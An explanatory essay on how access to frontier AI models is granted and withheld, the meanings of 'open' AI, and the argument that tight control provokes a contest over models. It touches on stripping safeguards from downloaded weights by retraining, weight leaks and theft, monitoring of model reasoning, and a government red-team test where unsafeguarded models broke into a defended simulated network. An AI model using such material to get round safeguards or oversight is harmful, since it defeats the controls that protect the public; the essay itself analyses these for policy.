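# Open standards or controlled access: who may use frontier AI models, and the risk of a contest over them

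## How access to frontier models is given and withheld

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable in existence. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon fit this description in early December 2026. People use such models to write software, analyse data and do scientific research. The models are also good enough at biology and at finding security flaws that their makers worry about who else might use them. All three companies are American, and all three keep their best models on computers that they or their business partners run. Customers send requests to these computers and receive answers, so the companies can decide who may use a model, for what purpose and for how long. Governments have begun to take part in those decisions.

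### Weights and hosted access

A model of this kind is a very long list of numbers, which training adjusts until the model performs well. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the finished numbers, called weights, as the part that captures what the model has learned. Inkling, which the American start-up Thinking Machines released in July 2026, has 975 billion weights, according to IBM. At two bytes per weight, a common format, they take up about two terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. The file is easy to copy. Running the model takes a rack of specialised chips, but anyone who has the file and the chips can do it without asking permission.

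With hosted access, by contrast, the weights stay on the provider's computers, and people use the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) points out that a model is both a tool and information, in the form of a file that people can inspect and copy. A hosted service lets people use the tool without letting them inspect or copy the file.

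Shevlane doubts that a developer can get the same control by publishing only part of a model. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose answers were often offensive, by releasing it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The model was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it without restriction. A publisher also cannot take information back once it is published, and those who have it can pass it on.

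### From staged release to two versions of one model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. It feared the model could be used for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media, so at first it published only the smallest of four sizes, with 124 million parameters. The next two followed in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) is OpenAI's own account of this "staged release". Researchers had time to study each size before the next came out, and four outside institutions worked with OpenAI on misuse, bias and detection. OpenAI monitored public forums and found some talk of misuse but almost no action, though it could not rule out less visible work by states. A group of students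 at Brown University built and published a similar model, partly to show that they could. Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy would not last, since motivated people could replicate the work from what OpenAI had already described.

OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, and let approved users in through an API. Shevlane treated this as an early case of what he named structured access, in which the developer limits what people can do with a model and stops them from altering or rebuilding it to escape those limits. This fails if the weights get out. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) records that Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022 and the weights leaked 12 days later. By 2026 developers had refined the idea and were selling the same model in two versions, one with fewer safeguards. Anthropic first limited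 its Mythos Preview model to a small group of organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing. Less than three months later it put a model of that class, Fable 5, on general sale with safeguards against hacking and sensitive biology, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). It also released Mythos 5 to selected defenders, describing it as the same underlying model "with the safeguards lifted in some areas". The current versions are Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

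### The ladder of access

Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide any decision about access into three choices: which part of the model to share, what people may do with it, and who gets access. These choices can vary independently, so any single scale is a simplification, but the six levels in the table cover most of what developers offer. They run from the fewest users to the most freedom. This order does not rank the versions by strength, and a vetted customer often gets more out of a model than the general public does.

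| Rung | What the user can do | What the provider can see | What the provider can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Staff run the model, and some of them change it | All use | Everything |
| Selected partners | Run a model before others can, often with fewer safeguards | Requests and answers from a few known users | All access, at once |
| Vetted customers | Do approved work with fewer refusals | Requests and answers, plus identity and stated purpose | The special approval, or the whole account |
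| General hosted access | Put the model to any permitted use, within its safeguards | Requests and answers, which many providers keep for a time | An account, a capability or the model itself |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | Train a custom version without holding a copy | The training examples as well as later use | The custom version, along with the model under it |
| Downloadable weights | Run, alter, copy and pass on the model | Nothing, if users run it on their own machines | Only future versions |

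Even employees' access to a model can depend on safety checks. Before staff could use GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, the model had to pass an alignment evaluation, which checks whether it stays within the limits people set for it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the weights, and monitoring of the model's full working, including its written reasoning. A model can stay at this internal stage for some time. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened these protections, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

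The developer next gives access to partners it selects. Fortune (2026) reported that the first outsiders to get Astra's full cybersecurity abilities included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations, so nobody outside could judge the selection. Paying customers were to get Astra with its ordinary safeguards within days of its launch on 3 September, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

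People can apply for vetted access. OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive work such as malware analysis, and Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that also test systems by attacking them with permission. An individual who wants Blue needs a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, and even then approval is not automatic. OpenAI states that a contract alone does not guarantee a company access. Approved users must switch on a setting to get a model that refuses fewer security requests. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* is similar. Google runs background checks on applicants and requires approved organisations to track which employees use the model. It also forbids them to share or resell access. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI has the same ban but lets some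 security companies build the models into services for their own clients.

OpenAI can revoke a user's vetted status if they turn off a required security setting, and it does not offer the status in every region. After finding a fault in its own verification process, it removed the affected Blue users and told them to reapply, without promising to readmit them. When a check fails, support staff can neither overrule the result nor explain it. In September OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced security abilities to Blue users after the first testers, but in November it was still giving Blue users both Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard safeguards.

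When most people talk about using AI, they mean general hosted access. Anyone on a suitable paid plan can use Fable 5.2, and developers can buy it through the API for $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) of input and $40 per million of output. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the same prices for Mythos, the less guarded version, so vetting rather than price separates the two groups of customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, when a safeguard flags a request to Fable, the system usually passes it to an older, weaker model, which is Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. The safeguards lower performance very little on a benchmark of scientific research, where Fable scores 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. Anthropic gives cybersecurity results only for Mythos, so readers cannot tell from them how much the safeguards reduce performance where they matter most. OpenAI's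 monitoring can also interrupt a job midway. According to OpenAI, a ChatGPT user may get a chance to review the action and continue, while a task running through the API stops.

A provider that hosts a model can also read what passes through it. By default Anthropic keeps data from Fable and Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring, though it exempts some eligible customers. It is also introducing a system that runs the checks on records in the customer's own storage. A provider can also retire a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement. GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, shuts down on 11 December 2026, and software that depends on it has to move to another model by then.

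Fine-tuning means further training on a customer's own examples, to fit the model to a specialised task. Customers can do this through an interface, changing how the model behaves without holding its weights. OpenAI is ending fine-tuning for self-serve customers. It stopped accepting new ones in May 2026, and existing customers can start no new training jobs after 6 January 2027. Their custom models will keep working until OpenAI retires the models underneath. Google has instead expanded access to fine-tuning, at least below its top range. In November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* announced general availability of fine-tuning for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to the generation before Gemini 4.

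None of the three companies releases the full weights of its best model, but Thinking Machines does. It put Inkling's weights on Hugging Face, a public repository, and also offers fine-tuning of the model through its own hosted service, as Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported. Users who download the weights can remove safeguards through further training, at little cost, and Özcan and colleagues stress that nobody can undo the release. A licence may forbid some uses, but enforcement is weak. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly banned this. Kembery and colleagues add that developers and governments lose sight of who is using the model and how. The same lack of outside control attracts users, because nobody else reads their requests or decides when the model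 will stop working.

### Who can close a gate

The developer has the most ways to give or withhold access, since it writes the safeguards, approves the users and sets the retirement dates. It often shares control with a cloud host, a company that rents out computing power and also sells models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all carry Fable 5.2. Hosts also helped to ration Mythos Preview, the earlier restricted model. In April 2026 Google offered it to a select group of its cloud customers, according to Gerstenhaber (2026), a Google vice president. When one of a reseller's customers breaks the rules, a host may act against the reseller's entire project, cutting off its other customers too. To help prevent this, Google Cloud introduced labels in November that let a reseller tie a violation to a single end user.

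A government can shut off a model by giving orders to the companies that run it. In June 2026 a US export-control directive barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone in response. Governments can also demand access. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, notes that the European Union's AI Office has published legal powers to request documents from developers and to evaluate their models. Companies can resist mainly through the courts, and RUSI recalls that Microsoft promised its European customers it would sue if any government ordered it to suspend service.

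Chip suppliers can restrict access earlier, before a model is trained, but their restrictions take effect more slowly. Axios reported that Thinking Machines trained Inkling on Nvidia's hardware, and a developer that cannot buy or rent such chips cannot train a large model. Refusing new orders does little to stop a model already running on chips the supplier has delivered. But it does restrict people who have downloaded a model's weights, whom the developer cannot cut off, because they still need hardware to run the model. Suppliers' control may weaken, since RUSI sees Chinese companies catching up in developing their own chips.

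## Four meanings of openness

People who write about AI use "open" for at least four things: weights that anyone can download, a system that anyone can study and rebuild, a technical specification that anyone can implement, and a service that most people can afford. Someone who can download a frontier model but cannot afford the chips to run it has access in some senses but not others. Governments have not always distinguished between these meanings. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, points out that a 2024 US government report dealt almost entirely with the release of weights, and that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan equated "open source" with "open weight". They prefer to judge each part of an AI system separately, from the chips and the data to the people who build it, because a company can open one part while keeping another closed.

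### Open weights and open-source AI

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Özcan and colleagues add that users must be free to modify it. The maker may keep everything else secret, including the training data and the code used to train it. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is a typical case. Z.ai released the weights under the MIT licence, a software licence with almost no conditions, but *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the training data and methods as undisclosed. The weights are only numbers, so users cannot learn from them what the model was trained on or read them as a programmer reads source code.

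Open-source AI has to meet a stricter definition, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the most widely accepted definition of open-source software, published in October 2024. It requires that users have four freedoms, reproduced in ADMIN Magazine's *Open Source AI Definition Now Available*: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes.

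People can do little to study or modify a system without the right materials, so the Open Source Initiative (OSI) also specifies what a developer must provide. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists the software that prepared the training data, the software that trained the system, the resulting weights, and all the training data that the developer can legally share. Training code is included because it has no common standard. Ordinary open-source software needs no such rule for compilers, which turn source code into programs a computer can run, because compilers mostly follow shared standards.

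Data was the most disputed part of the definition. Some participants wanted developers to release all of it, since outsiders cannot otherwise reproduce a system in full. The OSI replied that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because the law often lets a developer train on data that it may not pass on, such as medical records. It settled on four classes of data. Developers must share data that is free to copy. For the two classes that others can view or buy, they must say where to get the data. They must describe data that nobody may share in enough detail that a hospital, for example, could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients' records. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* (2025) reads the definition more loosely, as requiring detailed information about the data but not the data itself. On either reading, a skilled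 person should be able to build a substantially equivalent, though perhaps not identical, system.

Few well-known models meet the OSI's definition. OSI volunteers who tested it found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, while Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not. The OSI stresses that these results do not certify the models. None of the models that passed was at the frontier even in 2024, and the most capable systems do not yet meet the definition.

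The Model Openness Framework, which the Linux Foundation backs, grades models by how open they are, whereas the OSI passes or fails them. Its lowest class, Open Model, covers the weights, the architecture and basic documentation. Open Tooling adds the code for training and testing, and Open Science adds the data and a research paper. An OSI draft, *version 0.0.7.1*, took its checklist of components from the framework. Under both schemes, every open-source AI system has open weights, but most open-weight models are not open-source AI.

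### Two kinds of standard

An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, so that products from different makers work together. One example is the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 as a common way to connect models to outside tools and data. OpenAI and Google adopted it the following year. Claude works with any tool that follows the protocol, but Anthropic has never released Claude's weights. A company can therefore use an open standard to connect its model to other products while keeping the model itself closed.

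Wide use does not make a format an open standard. Many providers accept requests in the format that OpenAI designed for its own service, and *GLM-5.4* (Willison, 2026) reports that Z.ai does too. A shared format makes it easier for customers to switch providers. But companies that copy a competitor's format depend on that competitor's decisions unless they have a settled specification and the right to implement it.

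"Standard" has a different sense in AI policy, where it often means a rule about how developers must test a model or who may have it. Özcan and colleagues use "standard-setters" to mean bodies such as government safety institutes, which assess models and define how much risk is acceptable, whereas an engineer would take the term to mean a committee that agrees on file formats. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a developer should release weights, so one company could publish, after very little testing, a kind of model that another thought too dangerous. Europe's closest equivalent was the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guideline from July 2025 that advises developers of both open and closed models to put core safety measures in place before release.

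A technical standard usually lets more people connect to a system, while a safety or access standard may keep some of them out. Meeting one kind of standard does not help a model meet the other. A model that follows every published protocol may never have been tested for dangerous knowledge of biology. The OSI deliberately left safety out of its definition and treats responsible development as a separate discussion. A call for "open standards" in AI is therefore unclear unless its author says which kind they mean.

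### Availability without openness, and the reverse

Broad availability means that most people and organisations can use a capability at a price they can pay, whatever the technical arrangement. The free version of ChatGPT comes close, because anyone in a country where OpenAI offers it can use it without paying, even though the weights are secret. Which capability is available also matters, because a free service may offer a good model but not the best one.

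Kimi K3 is nearly the opposite case. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, announced it on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. In its *Kimi K3 Tech Blog*, the company gives the model's size as 2.8 trillion parameters and concedes that it trails the best proprietary models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, which is a little over half a byte per parameter.

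Running Kimi K3 requires expensive hardware. Moonshot divided most of the model into 896 blocks called experts, and the model uses only 16 of them at a time. Each token uses about 104 billion weights, under 4% of the total. This saves a great deal of computation but very little memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be kept loaded. The Chinese technology writer 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. They would cost more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) and draw about 45 kilowatts at full load, far more than an ordinary home's electricity supply can deliver. 张 (2026), in *月之暗面宣称Kimi K3是“每人可用”的大模型，实则最低入场券200万*, gives a lower minimum of 2 million yuan (about $300,000). A machine at that price would presumably serve fewer people,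 or serve them more slowly. Even the cheaper machine would be too expensive for households and most small businesses.

Most people will therefore use K3 as they use a closed model, by sending requests to somebody else's computers. On release day, Willison counted seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. At that rate, the $2.5 million for the recommended hardware would buy about 170 billion output tokens. Owning the hardware makes sense mainly for an organisation that uses the model very heavily or cannot send its data outside.

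Moonshot also kept some control over those providers. A company that hosts models for others must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected's *Kimi's tightrope* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. So a laboratory that can afford the chips may run K3 without dealing with Moonshot, but the businesses through which most people would reach it need Moonshot's consent. Willison notes that Moonshot calls this "open weight" rather than open source.

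### A licence with a security review

For GLM-5.3, its flagship until November 2026, Z.ai dropped the MIT licence it had used for GLM-5.2 and wrote its own. noze's *GLM-5.3* describes the new text as almost word for word the MIT licence, with one added condition. A company that hosts models for others must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion over any 12 consecutive months. *Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the clause that leaves the scope and method of the review to be "reasonably determined by Z.AI". The condition does not cover companies that build the model into a finished product or only pass requests on to another host.

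The threshold is 500 times as high as Moonshot's and affects only a few giants such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For everyone else, the licence works much like the MIT licence. But the clause is broader than Z.ai's account of it. *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reported that Z.ai executive Li Zixuan said a company above the threshold needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 to outside customers. The text that Brand and Lambert quote applies to "any commercial purpose", so read literally, it would require Microsoft to pass the review before its own programmers used the model at work. Brand and Lambert also note that the licence does not define "affiliates", although the term in the Chinese version has a meaning in Chinese law.

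GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model, since anyone can download and run it. It is not open-source AI, because some users need permission and Z.ai decides what they must do to get it. Z.ai's review of these users is also an access standard in the policy sense, written by a private company for a model that everyone else can download freely. The review can do little to keep the model from criminals, because they are unlikely to run the $10 billion hosting businesses it covers. Z.ai's main precaution was to spend two extra weeks on safety tests before releasing the weights, because of the model's skill in cybersecurity.

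Brand and Lambert see a wider shift in 2026. Google and Meta have moved their open models to Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence, while the leading Chinese developers have added conditions. Developers also differ in when they release weights. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 in November, it sold access first and promised to release the weights once it had finished "safety hardening". On 2 December the French company Mistral began offering the model from servers in Europe at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, the same list price as GLM-5.3.

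The table shows which of the four meanings apply to each of these cases. An entry of "no" under open-source AI can have several causes, but for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 the licence alone is enough for a "no".

| Meaning | Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | Free ChatGPT | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | Anyone can download and run the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Open-source AI | Anyone can use, study, modify and share the system, and has the materials to do so | No | No | No; most hosts need an agreement | No; the largest hosts need a review |
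| Open standard | The product connects to others through a published specification that anyone may implement | Yes, for tools and data | Users do not need one to chat | Depends on the host | Depends on the host |
| Broad availability | Most people can use it at a price they can pay | Partly, through paid plans | Yes, within OpenAI's limits | Through hosts, but seldom on users' own machines | Through hosts, at a low price |

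### What open models leave unchanged

Even a model that passed every test in the table might do little to spread power over AI. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued this in *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters* (Nature, 2024). They accept that openness has benefits, because outsiders can examine a system, reuse it and build on it. But a company needs data, human labour, software frameworks and enormous computing power to create a large model, and a way to reach customers. A few large companies controlled most of these in 2024, and releasing a model does not transfer any of them. Openness can even help the companies that already lead. Meta and Google gave away PyTorch and TensorFlow, the frameworks many developers use to build models, which made it easier for them to fold outside work into their own products.

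This is a strong argument against assuming that a downloadable model will disperse power by itself. But Widder, Whittaker and West describe who owned what and do not compare an industry with open releases to one without them, so they do not show that open releases have no effect. K3 gives them some support. 张 concludes that the suppliers of computing infrastructure gained most from its release, and the cost of running it explains why. K3 also complicates their case, because a company outside the American giants built a model close to the frontier and let others host it. The hardware does not all have to come from Nvidia either, since Huawei had its Ascend chips ready to run K3 on the first day.

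James Landay, a director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, is more concerned with what scientists can learn. He calls the release of weights alone "open distribution" in the institute's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). A researcher who has only the weights cannot trace how the training data shaped a model's cultural assumptions, or check how fairly the data represented different groups. Landay wants developers to meet the Open Science class of the Model Openness Framework by releasing code, tools and either the training data or a description of it that others can audit. He adds that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, came from published research that other laboratories could study and improve.

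He is right about the data. Outsiders cannot reliably recover the training data from a finished model, so they cannot answer questions about cause and effect in training. But he goes too far when he says that they can only observe such a system from the outside. Anyone with the weights can examine the model's internal activity, alter it and retrain the model, none of which a hosted chatbot allows. The history of the transformer also supports asking for less than he does. Google's researchers spread the idea by publishing a paper explaining the method, and Moonshot published a technical report alongside K3's weights.

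Landay also wants researchers to test new designs at the scale of the largest models, and hopes universities will build leading systems of their own. With the data and code, they could learn how a company trained its model. They would still need enough computing power to repeat the training or try a different design at the same size, and Widder, Whittaker and West found that very few organizations have it.

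## The argument that tight control leads to a contest

When a few companies hold the most useful version of a technology, everyone else has a reason to try to get it, and the companies and their governments have a reason to stop them. An access contest is a struggle in which rivals spend resources to gain, deny or control the use of frontier models. It could involve stealing model weights, ordering a company to cut off foreigners, or spending billions on a domestic substitute. Under controlled access, a developer or government decides who may use a model and can withdraw permission. Some critics of this approach think it makes such a contest likely, and some also think the contest could do more harm than the misuse developers want to prevent.

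### Howard's essay and Leicht's forecast

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early and forceful version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and suggested that governments might license them. He was attacking a proposed law rather than companies' own choices, but his reasoning applies to any arrangement that lets only a few people or organizations have the full model.

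Howard compares a language model to a computer or a pen, a general-purpose tool whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse it. If a regulator insists on a guarantee, the developer has to keep the model private and offer the public only a restricted service. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its internal activity and use it to build a better one, so their lead grows. Anyone who wants money or power then needs the full model too. They might get the weights through bribery, blackmail or hacking, or train their own model, which Howard thought would cost about $100 million. They might also seek a senior job at a company that has a model, or in the government department that decides who may have one. Howard expects society to split into "haves" and "have-nots", and fears that the fight for power could set off the catastrophic misuse that regulators hoped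 to prevent.

Howard's cost estimate is out of date. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of training a new frontier model in the billions. Most of the large companies Howard had in mind could not afford that, so stealing a model looks more attractive by comparison.

Howard calls control pointless because weights are so easy to copy, yet he warns that control would concentrate power to a dangerous degree. Both can be true only if the weights leak to some people and not to others. He describes this outcome, since his "haves" include organised crime and governments as well as big companies. But it requires security that keeps out law-abiding people and not thieves and spies. If a developer protected its weights well, power would still be concentrated, but criminals would not share in it.

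Howard expects a dangerous struggle only if AI becomes by far the most powerful technology in history. If AI stops improving, he thinks licensing would at worst be unnecessary and protect some established companies from competition.

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wrote *Cut Off* after Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026. He predicts that access to new models will be tiered, though he does not welcome this. US security agencies would get each new model first, then trusted defenders, most of them American companies, then customers who pass strict checks. Everyone else would wait a few months, and many would only ever use the model through a limited product such as a chatbot.

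Leicht gives three causes that reinforce one another: security worries, a shortage of computing power, and a US government that uses whatever it controls as leverage in other disputes. The security worries include distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A developer has a commercial reason to choose its customers carefully, because it cannot easily recover its research costs if a competitor can reproduce its model within six months. Leicht thinks countries without access could end up much poorer and less safe. He says the uneven benefits of past industrial revolutions led to mass migration, renewed conflicts and unstable democracies, among other things.

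So far the public has waited less time than Leicht expected, only days in the case of GPT-6 Astra. But paying customers got the version with safeguards, so his prediction about who would receive the least restricted models was more accurate.

### The argument in five steps

Neither writer sets out his reasoning as a list of premises, and they want different things. Howard favours open-source models, while Leicht would rather build more data centres and negotiate guarantees of access. But their arguments fit together as follows:

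1. The best models give their users an advantage that lesser access does not match.
2. A few parties decide who has these models.
3. The power to decide attracts others who want it, governments first.
4. Those who are shut out look for other routes, so control breeds a contest.
5. That contest is worse than wide release.

Governments come first because they have the motive and the legal means. Leicht gives the example of an intelligence agency that knows about unpatched flaws in widely used software. It would want to learn which flaws a new model can find, so that it could exploit them before anyone fixed them. Countries that lose access to other goods have often looked for substitutes. China put more effort into making its own chips after the United States restricted its supply, and the United States did the same with rare earth minerals after China threatened to withhold them.

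A reader can accept the first four steps and still reject the last, because keeping a biological weapon out of a terrorist's hands might be worth years of espionage and wasteful duplication. A general belief in spreading power also does not settle who should get which model. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* says that "the safer future is one where power is broadly distributed", yet the company withholds Astra's full hacking abilities from most of its customers.

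Simple arithmetic shows why the size of the advantage matters so much. Suppose an outsider would gain *G* from having the full model instead of the best one it can already use. If an attempt to get the model costs *c*, including any punishment, and succeeds with probability *p*, the attempt is worth making when

*p* × *G* > *c*.

A company with a 10% chance of gaining $1 billion should be willing to spend up to $100 million on the attempt. If a nearly equal model is on general sale, the gain might shrink to $50 million, and the same attempt would be worth at most $5 million. Tight control increases the gain (*G*) because it leaves outsiders with a worse alternative. But good security also lowers the chance of success (*p*) and raises the cost of an attempt (*c*). Howard and Leicht write much more about the size of the gain than about the difficulty of obtaining it, so their argument does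 not show that every increase in control produces more conflict.

### How much better the best models are

Outsiders may lack the newest model or have only a restricted form of it. Leicht worries mostly about people who have only last year's model, while Howard worries about the restricted service. In both cases, the gap has to be large and last long enough to be worth fighting over.

Falling prices suggest that an older model's disadvantage does not last. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than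 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), finds that electricity, batteries and DNA sequencing never fell in price that fast.

Prices fall fastest when a level of performance is new, by 66% a quarter at first and by 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may be able to charge extra for a new ability only briefly, until competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, controlling access to any one ability is very valuable for months rather than years.

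Many buyers do not need the best model. Martindale (2026) reported in *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* that mid-tier models delivered 90% of the capability of flagship models at one-sixth of the cost. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. Models like these are probably good enough for someone who translates documents or writes routine software.

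Estimates of how fast prices are falling vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from about threefold to a thousandfold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, analysed more than 21,000 listed prices for 3,208 models and found a much slower decline of 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half, after adjusting for quality. Part of the difference may be that Roodman and Bye follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, whereas Zhu's index covers the wider market. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling. Newer models reason at length before they answer, and the number of tokens they use has grown faster than the price per token has dropped.

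Leicht has a more basic objection. A model as good as Mythos may be very cheap next year, but its successor will not be, and a bank defending itself against attackers who use the successor gains little from cheap access to the older model. People who compete directly, as attackers and defenders do, care about how their model compares with their opponent's.

Cybersecurity offers the clearest evidence that the newest models can do things older ones cannot. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. AISI's earlier test networks each contained a deliberate weak route for models to find, but this one did not. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models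 available in July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times and GPT-6 Astra 11 times, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

Almost any criminal could afford $168, but most people lack the same access, because AISI had turned off the safeguards that apply to public users. The test bears on both gaps, since an older model failed outright and ordinary customers cannot count on the newest one to do the same work. The result is limited because no human defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI had intended. Breaking into networks is also one of the abilities that developers restrict most tightly, so the gap between public and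 unrestricted access may be much smaller in other work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported a trial of six models on the research group's own office tasks in November. None met the group's standard for employees, not even Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

Outsiders have recently been catching up within months. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, matched closed models that were four to seven months older. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. According to Aspen Digital, XBOW, a company that uses AI to test computer systems by attacking them, judged that GLM-5.2 would have been the next Mythos if it had come out half a year earlier. The narrowing gap counts against Howard's claim that those with full access will pull steadily further ahead. But AISI warned that its result did not predict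 whether open models would repeat the large jumps of April 2026. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment with the American government's testing centre, found that the larger Kimi K3, released in July, was significantly weaker at hacking than the newest frontier models.

The first premise is therefore true of some tasks for some months at a time. That is too short for whoever has the newest model to become a permanent ruling class, but it may be long enough to break into a bank's systems, and each new generation of models reopens the gap. People whose work pits them directly against someone with the best model have a strong reason to want it, while most others can wait.

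### Shortages without a gatekeeper

Leicht argues that access to frontier models would still be scarce if every developer dropped its restrictions, because every answer from a large model uses time on expensive chips, which the developer then cannot sell to anyone else. An extra copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing to supply, so a software company like Microsoft gains by selling to as many people as possible. Leicht notes that Anthropic was so short of capacity that it looked for spare data centres, including one belonging to its rival xAI.

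In November, Epoch AI still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply, even though the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. Developers have to ration access by charging more, making customers wait or favouring some customers over others. Leicht thinks the US government might insist that developers serve American companies first. Congress has already considered a similar rule for chips, in a proposal called the GAIN Act.

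Some of the contest would therefore happen without any deliberate control, which weakens the claim that control causes it. Control and scarcity are also hard to tell apart. A foreign company that receives no access may not know whether the developer lacked chips, doubted the company's security or was trying to please the US government. If the company suspects a political motive, it will look for another supplier, even if the real reason was a shortage.

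### Three imagined markets

Real markets mix several kinds of control, so it helps to imagine simpler ones.

In the first hypothetical case, one firm builds a model far better than any other and sells it to nobody, using it only to invent products and trade on financial markets. Outsiders cannot distil the model because they never see its answers, and the firm has few points of access to guard. If the firm kept the model secret, there would be no contest over it at first. But the firm's profits would eventually reveal the model's existence, and rivals, having no substitute, would then have a strong incentive to bribe its staff or steal the weights. The government would probably act before they succeeded, since it could demand the model by law. This case fits Howard's argument best, but even here good security might limit the contest to one between the firm and its own government.

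Suppose three firms have equally good models and sell them to everyone at the same price, with the same safeguards. Nobody is shut out, so ordinary customers have little reason to steal a model, and they can switch if one firm treats them badly. The firms' employees would still have the unrestricted versions, however. The firms could also change their terms next year, and if all three are in one country, its government could order them to cut off foreigners. Equal treatment today therefore removes much of the motive for a contest, but outsiders may still want a guarantee that it will continue, and a foreign defence ministry might build its own model in case it does not.

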